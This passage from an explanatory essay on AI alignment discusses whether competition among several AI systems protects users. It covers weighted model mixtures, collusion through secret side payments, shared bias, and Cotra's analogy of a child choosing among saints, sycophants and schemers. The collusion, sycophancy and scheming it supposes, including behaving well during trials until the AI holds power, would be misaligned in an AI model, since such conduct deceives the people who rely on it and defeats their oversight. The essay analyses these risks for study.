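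They did the same with films, using average ratings from real people as the target. The best weighted average reduced the error by about 71 percent, or 75 percent if the weights didn't have to add up to 1. A simple average of all the versions did worse than the best single version, so the choice of weights matters. In a third test, they compared nine language models with individual Americans who had answered opinion surveys. A weighted combination of the models again came closer to people's answers than any single model.

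These tests support the claim that a mixture can be better aligned than its parts. They don't show that competition would produce the mixture, because the researchers chose the weights using part of the answers and tested them on the rest. To study competition, they simulated small games with at most six AI systems, in which the user picks the best one. Her payoff was never below the theoretical limit and was usually above it. In most cases, adding a second system already helped her considerably. But these games had only a few possible actions and no back-and-forth conversation, so they differ greatly from a market of real AI products.

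### Collusion and shared bias

The proof covers AI systems that change their behavior one at a time, so it doesn't rule out a deal between them. In the courtroom, a deal wouldn't benefit both systems, because the defence's system gains 0.33 when the prosecutor's stays silent, while the prosecutor's loses 0.67. But if the defence's system had three times as much at stake, it would gain 1 from the silence and could secretly pay the other system 0.8 to keep quiet, leaving both better off. The judge would be back to 1.67. Her utility is still a weighted sum of the systems' utilities, with a smaller weight on the defence, so the condition still holds and only the payment has changed.

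Adding more systems doesn't remove a bias that they all share. If each of them overvalues the same treatment by 0.2, so does every weighted average of them. Under the guarantee, the patient could then still lose up to 0.2, however many systems the doctor consults. AI systems from different companies might share a bias because they learn from similar data, or because all of them would benefit if people relied on AI more.

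Collina and colleagues suggest that errors might cancel out if developers all aim at the user's values and miss in random directions. By their formula, with ten possible actions and ten possible states of the facts, about 500 independent systems are enough for 99 percent confidence that ε is at most 0.1. Fewer might be enough in practice, since the formula is conservative. But a handful of companies that use similar methods can't supply hundreds of independent systems.

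The result also assumes that the user draws the right conclusions from what the systems tell her. The judge has to know that the defence's system vouches for half of the guilty defendants. If she took it at its word, she would acquit even when ignoring it would have been better. This problem grows as AI systems get more capable, because the user has to work out both what they know and how they choose what to say.

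### Judging a more capable delegate

Cotra's eight-year-old heir faces a severe form of this problem. He has to hire an adult to run his company, and he has no trustworthy adult to advise him. Cotra divides the candidates into saints, who want to look after him, sycophants, who will do whatever pleases him in the short run, and schemers, who want the company for themselves. All three have reason to give him answers he likes.

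The boy can set candidates a trial task, but it helps only if the wrong candidates do worse at it. Suppose one candidate in ten is a saint and 95 percent of saints pass. If 95 percent of the others pass too, a candidate who passes still has only a one-in-ten chance of being a saint. If half of the others fail, the chance rises to about one in six. A sycophant may even do better than a saint, because the saint might tell the boy that he can't spend the company's money on a theme park.

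Adults often hire people who know more than they do, and often benefit from it. A patient can't tell whether her surgeon made the right decision, but another surgeon can, and a court may listen to him. The eight-year-old hiring a manager could try something similar by asking each candidate to find faults in the others' plans. As with the prosecutor and the defence, this might work if a candidate gained by exposing a rival and could explain the fault in terms the boy understood. It would work less well for advice that every candidate had reason to give, such as to sign whatever his manager puts in front of him.

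Developers can test a saved copy of an AI system repeatedly, as the Go attackers did with KataGo, while the boy sees each candidate only once. But both can learn only how a candidate behaves during a trial, when it has little power. A manager who means to take the company has good reason to run it well until the boy gives him the authority to sell it.
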